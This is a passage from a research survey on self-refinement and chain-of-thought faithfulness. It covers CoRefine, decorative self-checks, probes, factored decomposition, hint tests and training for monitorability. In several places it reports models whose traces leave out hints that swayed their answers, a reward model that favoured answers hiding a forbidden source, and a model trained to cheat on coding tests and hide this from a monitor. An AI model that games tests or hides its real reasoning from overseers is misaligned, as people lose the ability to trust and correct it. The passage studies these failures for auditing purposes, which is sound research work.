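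Most of the largest gain also came without self-criticism. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 29.4% of the time. Refinement raised this to 58.0%, and refinement without the critique raised it to 55.6%. Many first attempts may have been unfinished or badly formatted, in which case another pass could fix them without finding any mistake in the reasoning.

For some models and rounds, the correction step made more individual answers wrong than it fixed. The vote hid much of this harm because the newly wrong answers were often isolated. The paper's worked example, which Bilal and colleagues present as a successful correction, shows that a correction can make the reasoning worse without changing the answer. A triangle has two equal sides, AB and BC, so the angles at A and C must be equal. The model already had the right answer, 28°, when a critique led it to rewrite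 its argument. It then wrongly treated the angles at B and C as equal, but still reached 28°.

### Reasoning models

Prompted self-correction should be less useful for current reasoning models than it was for GPT-3.5. Current models start with higher accuracy, so they have more right answers to spoil, and their remaining errors are ones that their own checks failed to catch. At 95% accuracy, a model that fixes a tenth of its errors still becomes less accurate overall if it spoils more than about 1 in 190 of its right answers.

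When Ma and Zhang had reasoning models answer again from scratch, the new answers rarely changed the result of a vote. *Thinking Past the Answer* found that models often reached a right answer and then abandoned it within the same trace, so part of the difficulty is stopping at the right time.

Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, built a system called CoRefine to make this decision:

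1. The model answers, and the software records its confidence at each token, using the same measure as *Deep Think with Confidence*.
2. The software averages these values into 16 numbers that show how confidence changed over the trace.
3. A small neural network, the controller, reads the numbers and decides whether to stop, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach.
4. Unless it stops, the model tries again with the problem, short summaries of its earlier attempts and an instruction that matches the decision.

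The system allowed up to 20 rounds but used 2.7 on average. The change in confidence over a trace was more informative than the confidence at the start. Wrong traces started with slightly higher confidence than right ones but ended with lower confidence.

The controller resembles a small trained verifier, although it never reads the text. It learned from thousands of traces labelled using the correct answers, so the method isn't purely intrinsic self-correction.

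Jin and colleagues compared CoRefine with voting on four mathematics competitions, using three open reasoning models. The filtered vote uses confidence to select or weight fresh samples, but doesn't revise them:

| Model | Competition | One answer | Vote over 20 | Filtered vote over 20 | CoRefine | CoRefine's tokens, as a share of the plain vote's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 82.0% | 90.6% | 91.3% | 90.0% | 21% |
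| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 77.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-8B | BRUMO 2025 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 86.7% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.0% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 80.7% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 82.7% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 78.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 86.7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 52.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 64.7% | 38% |
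| PaCoRe-8B | AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 90.0% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 63% |
| PaCoRe-8B | AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 53% |
| PaCoRe-8B | BRUMO 2025 | 80.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 86.7% | 58% |
| PaCoRe-8B | HMMT 2025 | 60.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 68% |

CoRefine was much more accurate than a single answer. It was often about as accurate as a vote over 20 answers while using far fewer tokens, though it did worse than the vote on BRUMO with all three models. Its headline saving of about 190 times is so large because it compares 2.7 attempts with a vote over 512 samples. With DeepSeek-8B, the vote over 512 was less accurate than the vote over 20 on three of the four competitions.

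The filtered vote suggests that much of CoRefine's accuracy comes from the confidence signal rather than revision. The filtered vote scored higher than CoRefine in 11 of the 12 rows, although in eight of these the difference was less than half a problem. On HMMT, CoRefine beat DeepSeek-8B's plain vote by almost nine points, but filtering fresh samples by confidence gave nearly the same result. CoRefine's clear advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. Researchers could test whether revision contributes to this saving by keeping the controller but making the model start afresh each time the controller decides to continue.

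A hybrid version, CoRefine Tree, starts with several parallel samples and revises only those the controller rejects. In every row, it beat the filtered vote or came within a point of it, using 10–57% of the plain vote's tokens. But it solved most problems with the initial samples or one round of revision, so much of its success may come from sampling a few answers and stopping early.

The controller's decisions to stop were a useful but imperfect sign that the answer was right. On 94 of 120 problems, at least half of its decisions in the tree were to stop, and the final answer was right on 87 of these (92.6%). On HMMT, it was right on only 16 of 20 such problems. Some of the test problems may have been in the controller's training data. Jin and colleagues say they reserved 70% of the problems for evaluation, but these results cover all 30 problems in each competition.

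Self-refinement can take longer than voting even when it uses fewer tokens, because each revision has to wait for the previous attempt to finish, while the samples in a vote can run at the same time. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, CoRefine used 95% fewer tokens than a vote over 20 samples but took 38% longer.

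## How self-refinement changes faithfulness

Even when refinement makes answers more accurate, the resulting text may not accurately describe how the model reached them. A model can write a check that has no influence on its answer, or improve an explanation without making it more faithful. If a system shows only the last version, users can't see the earlier drafts, which may contain the real reason for the answer.

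### How often a self-check changes the answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "Wait, let me check that", and continue reasoning. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five mathematics benchmarks. The researchers used a language model to find every line that contained a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

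More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

These figures may understate how useful the checks are. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got over 80% of the problems right with its first answer, and a genuine check of a right answer should confirm it. A more informative measure is how often a model corrects a wrong answer, which Kang and colleagues report for two small models they trained on reasoning traces. After a wrong answer, the next one was right only about 4–6% of the time, and training on more examples of successful corrections didn't help. The study also leaves out checks that a model makes before its first answer, such as recalculating a square root.

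The researchers then stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a possible answer. This used 30% fewer tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, a quarter more errors. On MATH-500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The average loss is larger than the largest gain any of the eight models got from reflection, so the detector probably stopped some traces too early. Even so, the later text seems to matter on a small share of problems.

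d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for larger changes, where a model abandons its approach partway through a trace. On MATH-500, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did this in only 2.6% of traces. Those traces were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Hard questions explain some of the difference, because the gap shrinks from 18 points to 8 when the comparison is between traces for the same question. The rest may arise because a model that is already stuck is more likely to change its approach.

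The same model's accuracy rose from 32% to 41% when the researchers asked each question again with an added instruction to reconsider. The second attempt corrected 23% of the wrong answers and changed 23% of the right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because the model had started with more wrong answers than right ones.

### Whether the answer depends on the check

A check that leaves the answer unchanged may still have contributed to it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test this by altering the numbers in a step and, separately, in everything before it. If C is the text before the step s, C′ and s′ are the altered versions, and a is the model's original answer, the step's score is

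score = ½ |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + ½ |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)|

Suppose a model has found that the small triangle's perimeter is 30 cm and then writes the check "5 + 12 + 13 = 30". The first half of the formula measures whether altering this check makes the model less sure of 30. It probably won't, because the model has already worked out the answer. For the second half, the researchers change the earlier lines to make the third side 14 and the perimeter 31. If the model uses the check, it should return to 30 when the check is intact but not when it is altered. If the model ignores the check, it will answer 31 either way.

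Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it never moved the probability of the answer by more than one percentage point. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces and about 35% of those in Kimi-K2.6's were decorative. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy.

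They also examined cases where a model wrote a correct self-check but then ignored it and used the altered numbers, reaching a wrong answer. Adding a suitable vector to the model's internal states at the check led the model to the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. The text of the check was therefore good enough to correct the error, but the model had not used it.

A decorative check can mislead a reader about how thoroughly the model tested its answer, even if the check is true, as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 is. In a starker example from *Illusions of reflection* (2025), o4-mini had to write new test questions without copying existing ones, and it mentioned this rule in its reasoning while choosing a question that broke it. Across the models in that study, asking for reflection raised the pass rate, but 85% of the attempts the study counted repeated the original type of failure.

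### Backtracking and the final answer

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to a step that conflicts with their earlier reasoning in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted false restatements of a multiple-choice question's options into traces. Some restatements moved the options to different letters, so a model that relied on them should change its final letter to match. Others misstated the option the model had favoured, which should lead it to choose another. They wrote each insertion both as an ordinary next step and as backtracking, where the model appears to stop and recheck.

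A model passed if it pointed out the error and kept its conclusion, or accepted the error and changed its conclusion accordingly. The table shows the pass rates on GPQA Diamond. The last column shows how often the final answer followed the conclusion at the end of the trace after the researchers changed that conclusion.

| Model | New letters, ordinary step | New letters, backtracking | Corrupted option, ordinary step | Corrupted option, backtracking | Answer follows changed conclusion |
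|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 29% | 40% | 54% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32% | 46% | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 42% | 61% | 54% | 63% | 46% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46% | 63% | 55% | 66% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 69% | 54% | 69% | 20% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 40% | 63% | 57% | 63% | 30% |

Models passed more often with backtracking in every row, and in 21 of 24 comparisons when easier questions from MMLU are included. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue as planned, while a phrase that signals a recheck makes them reconsider. This fits the other results if a check influences a model more when it contradicts the earlier text. But the researchers wrote these steps, and a model's own checks usually agree with what it has already written.

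The last column probably overstates how unfaithful the models are. Some of the changed conclusions were bare assertions that a different option was correct, after a whole trace arguing for the original one, so ignoring them may be sensible. But models also ignored many conclusions that came with a plausible argument. QwQ-32B followed these in only about a quarter of cases.

In ordinary use, the answer probably follows the trace much more often. When Kang and colleagues cut traces off at a correct answer and let the model finish, the final answer differed from it less than 0.5% of the time. They chose traces that repeated the correct answer many times, so the final answer may differ more often on harder problems.

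The explanation a model writes after its trace can also affect its final answer. On GPQA, most of the models that Xiong and colleagues tested gave a different answer about 30% of the time or more when they had to answer immediately after the trace instead of explaining first. The researchers had altered the conclusions of these traces, so the rate may be lower for normal ones, but the result shows that the explanation can contain reasoning that is not in the trace.

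### What the model's internal states show

Another way to test a written check is to see whether the model had already settled on its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens after each step to see whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% inside the model, then compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. Across nine models, the two matched on only 62% of steps.

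In 58% of the mismatches, the model continued writing while this internal probability hardly changed. The researchers report that the model's answer never changed during these steps, but they had selected the steps for their stability, so this is close to true by definition. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is more informative. The method follows only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one.

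There is better evidence that backtracking reflects real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the trace could. But backtracking and apparent moments of insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in the model's belief. This doesn't prove that writing these passages caused the shifts.

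A model's internal states can also contain the result of a check before the model writes it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe could predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. Using the probe to decide when to stop saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. A model may therefore already have information about whether its answer is correct when it begins to "check" it in words, though the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information.

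If a self-check leads the model to change its answer, that is fairly good evidence that the model really reconsidered, while a check that confirms the original answer is much weaker evidence that the model tested anything.

### Rewriting an explanation after the answer

Refinement can also be applied to an explanation alone. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had four models answer questions from three datasets, explain their answers afterwards, and then criticise and rewrite the explanations. They compared several kinds of feedback, including:

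- **Written self-feedback.** The model reads its explanation and describes what is wrong with it.
- **Important words.** A feature attribution method estimates how much each word in the question contributed to the answer, and the feedback highlights the words that mattered most.

With the best method, the average share of unfaithful explanations fell by about a third, from 54.81% to 36.02%.

The list of important words gives the model information it might not have been able to report by itself. If the professor's opinion swayed the answer to the television question, attribution might highlight "Stanford professor", and the model could add this to its explanation. The explanation would be more useful to a reader, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to examine its own process. How much such feedback improves a score also depends on the test, since a test that mainly checks whether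 explanations mention influential words would favour feedback that supplies them.

This result also doesn't apply directly to reasoning traces. A model that rewrites an explanation after answering is describing a process that has already finished, so the new explanation can describe it more accurately. But when a model revises its reasoning, it carries out a new process that may also change the answer. The revised trace could faithfully describe the revision but omit how the model reached its first answer.

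### Correcting what a model claims to see

Models that take images as input can make false claims about them partway through a trace. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, call a trace visually faithful if its descriptions match the image. Their method works as follows:

1. A detector reads the trace and finds the first description that doesn't match the image.
2. The model rewrites that description, with up to three attempts.
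3. The model continues its reasoning from the corrected text, and the detector checks the new steps.

They tested this on ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a set of questions about visual details called MMVP. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the descriptions matched the images:

| Detector | Descriptions that don't match the image | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
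| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

All three detectors made the descriptions more accurate, but only Claude improved the answers. When the model checked its own descriptions, it removed less than a quarter of the errors, and its answers became slightly less accurate. Refinement in text-only reasoning also works best with outside feedback. Claude's result may be somewhat inflated because a related model was the judge, although Qwen's detector reduced the errors almost as much.

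Uppaal and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the image rather than with the model's process. For example, a model shown a picture of three dogs might write "there are three dogs" but answer "three" only because that is a common answer to such questions. Its description is accurate, but the trace is unfaithful to how it chose the answer. If another model miscounted, wrote "there are two dogs" and answered "two" for that reason, its description would be wrong but its trace would be faithful to its process.

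The researchers recognise that a model can answer from its internal representation of the image without using the written reasoning. Their two measures, correct descriptions and correct answers, can't rule this out even after the corrections. One test would be to change a corrected description to "two dogs" and see whether the answer changes too.

### What the final version leaves out

Suppose the prompt for the television question adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (D), 7.2%, which happens to be right. A refinement loop might go like this (the example is invented):

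1. In the first draft, the model writes that it isn't sure how to combine the percentages, so it will trust the professor and choose (D).
2. In its feedback, it notes that the answer needs working to show how 7.2% follows from the figures.
3. In the revision, it writes that 30% of people own a television and 24% of those have four or more, so the share is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%, and chooses (D).

Every line of the revision is correct, and most readers would prefer it to the first draft. But the full history shows that the model took its answer from the professor's opinion before doing any calculation, and that the feedback was a request for working to support that answer. Someone who saw only the revision might conclude that the model can solve such problems reliably. If the professor had chosen (B), the same process might have produced a neat argument for 24%, and nothing in the earlier answer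 would have warned the reader.

The revision may still be partly faithful, since the model may really have multiplied the two numbers, but it doesn't mention that the answer was in the prompt. In Madaan and colleagues' loop, the prompt for each revision includes the earlier drafts and feedback, so even if someone deleted the hint from the question, it could still influence the final answer through the first draft.

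Researchers could measure how a hint influences the revision through the first draft by using a version of causal mediation analysis, in which they rerun the revision step with a first draft written without the hint. Cutting or editing only the final text would miss this influence because the original first draft would still be in the prompt.

Common prompts make a model more likely to leave out what it changed and why. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used a version of Self-Refine with up to ten rounds. Each revision prompt called for a corrected solution with step-by-step reasoning, but not for an explanation of what had changed or why. A model that follows these instructions will normally write a complete new solution without mentioning the old one.

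Feedback can also remove a disclosure without anyone intending it. A critic checking for rigour will reasonably object to "I'll trust the professor", and the easiest fix is to delete the sentence. Ferreira and colleagues found that a reward model could favour answers that hid their use of a forbidden source. Refining an answer only to improve its working might have a similar effect.

Keeping the drafts helps only if one of them mentions the hint. If the first draft had argued for (D) without mentioning the professor, the full history would reveal no more than the final version. A reasoning model may also write its early drafts inside the raw trace, which most users never see.

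### The missing before-and-after measurement

No published study seems to directly measure the faithfulness of reasoning traces before and after a refinement loop, though one may exist. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) comes close by using a language model to judge whether a refinement follows coherently from the reasoning before it, but coherence is a form of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

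A version of the hint test could fill much of this gap. Researchers would take questions where a hint changed the model's first answer, run the refinement loop, and check whether the first draft, the final version and the full history disclose the hint. If 40 of 100 first drafts disclosed it but only 15 final versions did, refinement would have reduced disclosure in the displayed text. If 45 of the full histories disclosed the hint somewhere, showing only the final version would hide that disclosure in 30 cases.

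Researchers would also need to test whether the hint still affected the final answer. A revision might correct the reasoning enough that the model would give the same answer without the hint. There would then be less reason for the final trace to mention the hint, so a lower disclosure rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the trace had become less faithful.

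## Traces built so that they can be checked

Someone checking a trace may want proof that the answer is right, or a true account of how the model reached it. A formal proof provides only the first. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer to the television question is 7.2%. The model copies this figure, then writes a proof in Lean that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The proof checker accepts it, as it would accept the same proof from a model that had done the multiplication first. Conversely, a proof that the checker rejects may be an accurate record of how the model went wrong.

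The checker's guarantee also covers only the formal statement. If the model misread the question and proved that 24% of 100 is 24, the proof would be valid but irrelevant. Getting a true account of how the model reached its answer takes other methods, such as making the answer depend on the trace or training the model to disclose what influenced it.

### Letting a program produce the answer

In an ordinary trace, the answer doesn't have to agree with the reasoning before it. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023) enforces this agreement by having the model translate the question into a program or another formal language, which a solver then runs to produce the answer.

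For Huang and colleagues' problem about Christina's gift bags, the program might be:

bags = 16 × 0.75

cost = bags × 2

Running the program gives 12 bags and a cost of $24. The guarantee covers the step from program to answer. Anyone can rerun the program, and changing 16 friends to 20 will always raise the cost to $30. No hint can affect the answer at this step.

The step from question to program has no such guarantee. GPT-3.5's original mistake was to subtract the absent guests twice, and a model could easily write the same mistake into a program as bags = 16 × 0.75 × 0.75. The solver would run this without an error and return $18. A hint can also affect the translation. If the professor favours 24% for the television question, the model might write a program that returns 0.24, with no mention of the professor. The program would have produced the answer, but a reader wouldn't know why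 the model wrote that program.

*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic problems and claims that the reasoning is faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. This condition seems misplaced, because the solver's steps accurately show how the answer followed from the formulation even if the formulation is wrong. A correct formulation makes the answer right, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the formulation.

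Some systems make the translation easier to check. An example in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) places each formal rule beside the sentence it translates, so a reader can compare the two line by line. "Every dumpus is not red", for instance, appears next to a rule that makes "red" false for any dumpus. *SymbolLKG* (2026) instead uses a retry loop, in which the software sends any error message back to the model until the code runs or time runs out. Each retry requires another model call, and the loop repairs only code that fails to run, so the $18 program would pass on the first attempt.

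Lyu and colleagues combined their method with voting, which multiplies the number of tokens by the number of samples. They reported the best results at the time on 7 of 10 datasets, among methods that put only a few examples in the prompt, and saw this as a sign that faithfulness and accuracy support each other. An accuracy gain is plausible because a solver doesn't make arithmetic slips. But Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, point out that the study didn't explicitly measure faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues based their claim of faithfulness on how the system works, so the study doesn't show that the programs would do any better on a hint test.

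### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to keep hidden influences away from the reasoning. In their main method, factored decomposition, the model splits a question into sub-questions and answers each one in a separate context, where it can't see the original prompt. For "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?", it works like this:

1. The model writes two sub-questions, asking when each band formed.
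2. Two separate runs answer them, with 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore.
3. The model reads these answers and either writes more sub-questions or signals that it has enough information.
4. It sees the original question again, together with the sub-questions and their answers, and answers yes.

This takes at least five model calls, compared with two for an ordinary trace in the same experiment (one for the reasoning and one for the answer). The researchers also tested a cheaper version that writes the same kind of sub-questions and answers in a single context. They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, with 300 questions from each of four datasets:

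| Method | Accuracy | Early answering score (out of 100) | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With separate contexts, the answer depended more on the written reasoning and less on the user's suggestion, but accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The model scored 79.7% without reasoning when its prompt had the same number of worked examples, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from an ordinary trace.

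The improvement on all three tests is encouraging because the researchers didn't train the model on any of them. Differences in difficulty can't explain it either, because all the methods used the same model and questions. Relying on one test could mislead, though. Inserted mistakes changed the single-context version's answers three times as often as they did with an ordinary trace, but that version was also the most easily swayed by the user.

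Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the suggestion with any method, even when a wrong suggestion caused a smaller loss of accuracy. Separate contexts made the trace more faithful by weakening the suggestion's unmentioned influence. They can't remove that influence completely, because the model sees the full prompt when it writes the sub-questions and again when it combines the answers. On the television question, the professor's opinion could lead the model to ask only what share of owners have four or more sets, and an honest answer would be 24%.

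Separate contexts also caused new mistakes. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, then repeated them when it got no useful answer. These problems may be less common in current models, which follow instructions much better than a model from 2023.

### Checking each step against documents

When a model answers from documents, a reader can check whether the documents support each step. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call a step context-faithful if every claim in it comes from the documents or follows logically from them. They distinguish this from process faithfulness, the usual sense of faithfulness. A step can have either property without the other, as with Uppaal and colleagues' image descriptions.

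GRACE includes 437 traces in which people labelled every step, 2,044 in total. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the rate for ordinary traces could be quite different. But a right answer is poor evidence that the steps before it were sound.

Automatic checking works fairly well with a strong model. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified unsupported steps with an F1 score of 81.5 out of 100, while Qwen3-8B scored 49.6, or 71.2 after training on GRACE's data. Checking steps one at a time takes about five calls for a typical trace instead of one, and it doesn't clearly improve the results. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by one point and lowered Gemma-4-31B's by ten.

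Pham and colleagues also used a step checker as a reward during reinforcement learning. Rewarding only right answers made Qwen3-1.7B more accurate but lowered its average step score for context faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the checker's reward raised the score to 74.6 and improved accuracy further. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, adding it raised context faithfulness by only 0.6 to 3 points over rewarding right answers alone, and accuracy again rose slightly. The checker adds computation only during training.

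These gains may partly reflect the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B, which gave the scores above, had also helped label the data used to train the checker. Scores from a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, showed similar improvements, but another Gemma model had also helped label the data. The scores also measure only context faithfulness. Running the hint test on the same models before and after training would show whether their traces had become better accounts of how they reached their answers.

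### Asking the model afterwards

An auditor who suspects that something influenced a model's answer can ask the model about it. OpenAI tested this in its December 2025 work on monitorability. After a model answered, the researchers kept the prompt, trace and answer in its context and asked a question such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" The model then wrote a new trace and a reply, and a monitor read them.

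On average across four reasoning models and the full set of tests, follow-up questions made the models easier to monitor, especially at low effort settings. Asking repeatedly and giving the monitor all the new traces helped further. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the replies, which suggests that the traces revealed more than the replies did. That is a problem for customers of closed models, who usually can't read the raw trace.

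OpenAI calls these results preliminary and published the gains as charts without exact figures. The extra tokens are only needed when someone wants to inspect an answer, so the method could use much less compute than answering everything at high effort. But the auditor has to know what to ask. The model's reply is also new reasoning about an earlier answer, and it may be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one. Monitorability scores penalise false alarms, so the gains can't come just from models admitting to everything, but higher scores don't show that the models' accounts are complete.

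### Training models to disclose influences

Models rarely mention some influences on their answers, even when those influences are in the trace itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into models' traces and found that the models almost never mentioned extreme insertions, even when these had obviously changed the answer. They mentioned plausible insertions more often, but not reliably.

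Training could help, but a model might learn to mention only the kinds of hint it saw in training. The design in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) can detect this because some hints appear only in testing, such as a user saying they remember learning the answer at school. The training hints include a tick beside an option and a made-up answer key. A model that had learned to report only the training hints would do badly on the new ones.

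Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid hints and monitors altogether during training. They reward traces that carry information about the output. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z_1 to z_n, each followed by an output o_i that is |o_i| tokens long. The reward is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

Suppose the output is one token, "D", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after its own trace but 0.1 after each of three other traces. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If "D" has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which output follows a given trace, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

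The researchers tested this on models whose traces they had deliberately made worse. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide it from a monitor. After the new training, its rate of cheating fell from 86% of attempts to 27%, and the share of cheating that the monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Much of the change came from the model writing honest solutions rather than admitting to dishonest ones, so disclosure improved less than cheating fell.

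The main drawback was longer traces. Anwar and colleagues had trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, according to a language model judge. Their method recovered 56% of this drop but lost about 20% of the token savings. On AIME, which wasn't part of the training, it recovered 24% of the drop and lost about 28% of the savings. Accuracy on AIME and MMLU-Pro stayed the same or improved.

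They also measured something closer to faithfulness, the share of traces with at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the original gpt-oss-120b, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the average trace grew from 71 sentences to 115. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, and a longer trace has more chances to contain such a passage. The shortened model's result is a little more promising because influential passages also became more frequent within its traces, but those intervals overlap too. These results are weak evidence that the gains transfer to a measure the model wasn't trained on.

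The reward also doesn't always encourage a model to disclose that it relied on a hint. It compares traces written for the same prompt, so if the professor's opinion leads every sample to argue for 24%, each trace makes (B) about equally likely and gets almost no reward. Adding "I'm relying on the professor" wouldn't increase it. Anwar and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, and they describe monitorability as a weaker property than complete faithfulness.

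### A worked audit of one answer

An auditor can combine several of these checks on a single answer. Suppose the prompt for the television question includes a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B), 24%. The model chooses (B), and its trace contains an argument that 24% of television owners have four or more sets, but no mention of the professor. If the model is open-weight, the auditor could test this answer in four steps (the results are invented).

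The auditor samples the same prompt 20 times and gets (B) 17 times. The original answer was therefore typical of this model with this prompt, though it may still be wrong. If (B) had appeared only twice, the original trace would have been a poor guide to what the model normally does. The model might also credit the professor in one of the new traces, which would be a useful clue.

To test whether the professor's opinion influences the answer, the auditor replaces the opinion with a sentence of similar length that favours no answer. The model then chooses (B) in only 5 of 20 runs. A drop from 85% to 25% is unlikely to be chance, so the opinion makes the model choose (B) more often, and the trace leaves out an important influence. The auditor can't be certain that the opinion decided this particular run, since the model sometimes chooses (B) without it. If the rate had stayed at 85%, there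 would be no evidence that the opinion mattered, but the trace might still leave out some other influence.

**Corrupt a key step.** The auditor restores the original prompt and changes "24%" in the trace to the figure from another wrong option, (A), then lets the model continue. There are three likely outcomes:

- It usually chooses (A). The answer depends on the written step, although the trace may still leave out why the model took that step.
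- It usually stays with (B). The model may be ignoring the step, or it may be following the professor, whose opinion is still in the prompt. Repeating the test without the opinion would help to separate these.
- It usually chooses (D), 7.2%. The model has probably noticed the error and recalculated, so the test says little about how it used the original step.

If the model usually chooses (A), the professor's opinion and the written argument both affect the answer. The opinion may affect it partly by changing the argument. The auditor could test this by combining the original trace with the prompt that leaves out the professor.

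To verify the result independently, the auditor works from the question and calculates 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, so the right answer is (D) and the model was wrong. A program written by the same model is a less safe check because it could repeat the model's misreading. Independent verification shows whether the answer is right, but not how the model reached it. If the professor had suggested (D) and the model had agreed, its answer would have passed, even if it would have chosen something else without the professor's opinion. The user could then rely on that answer, but not on the trace as evidence that the model can solve similar problems without help.
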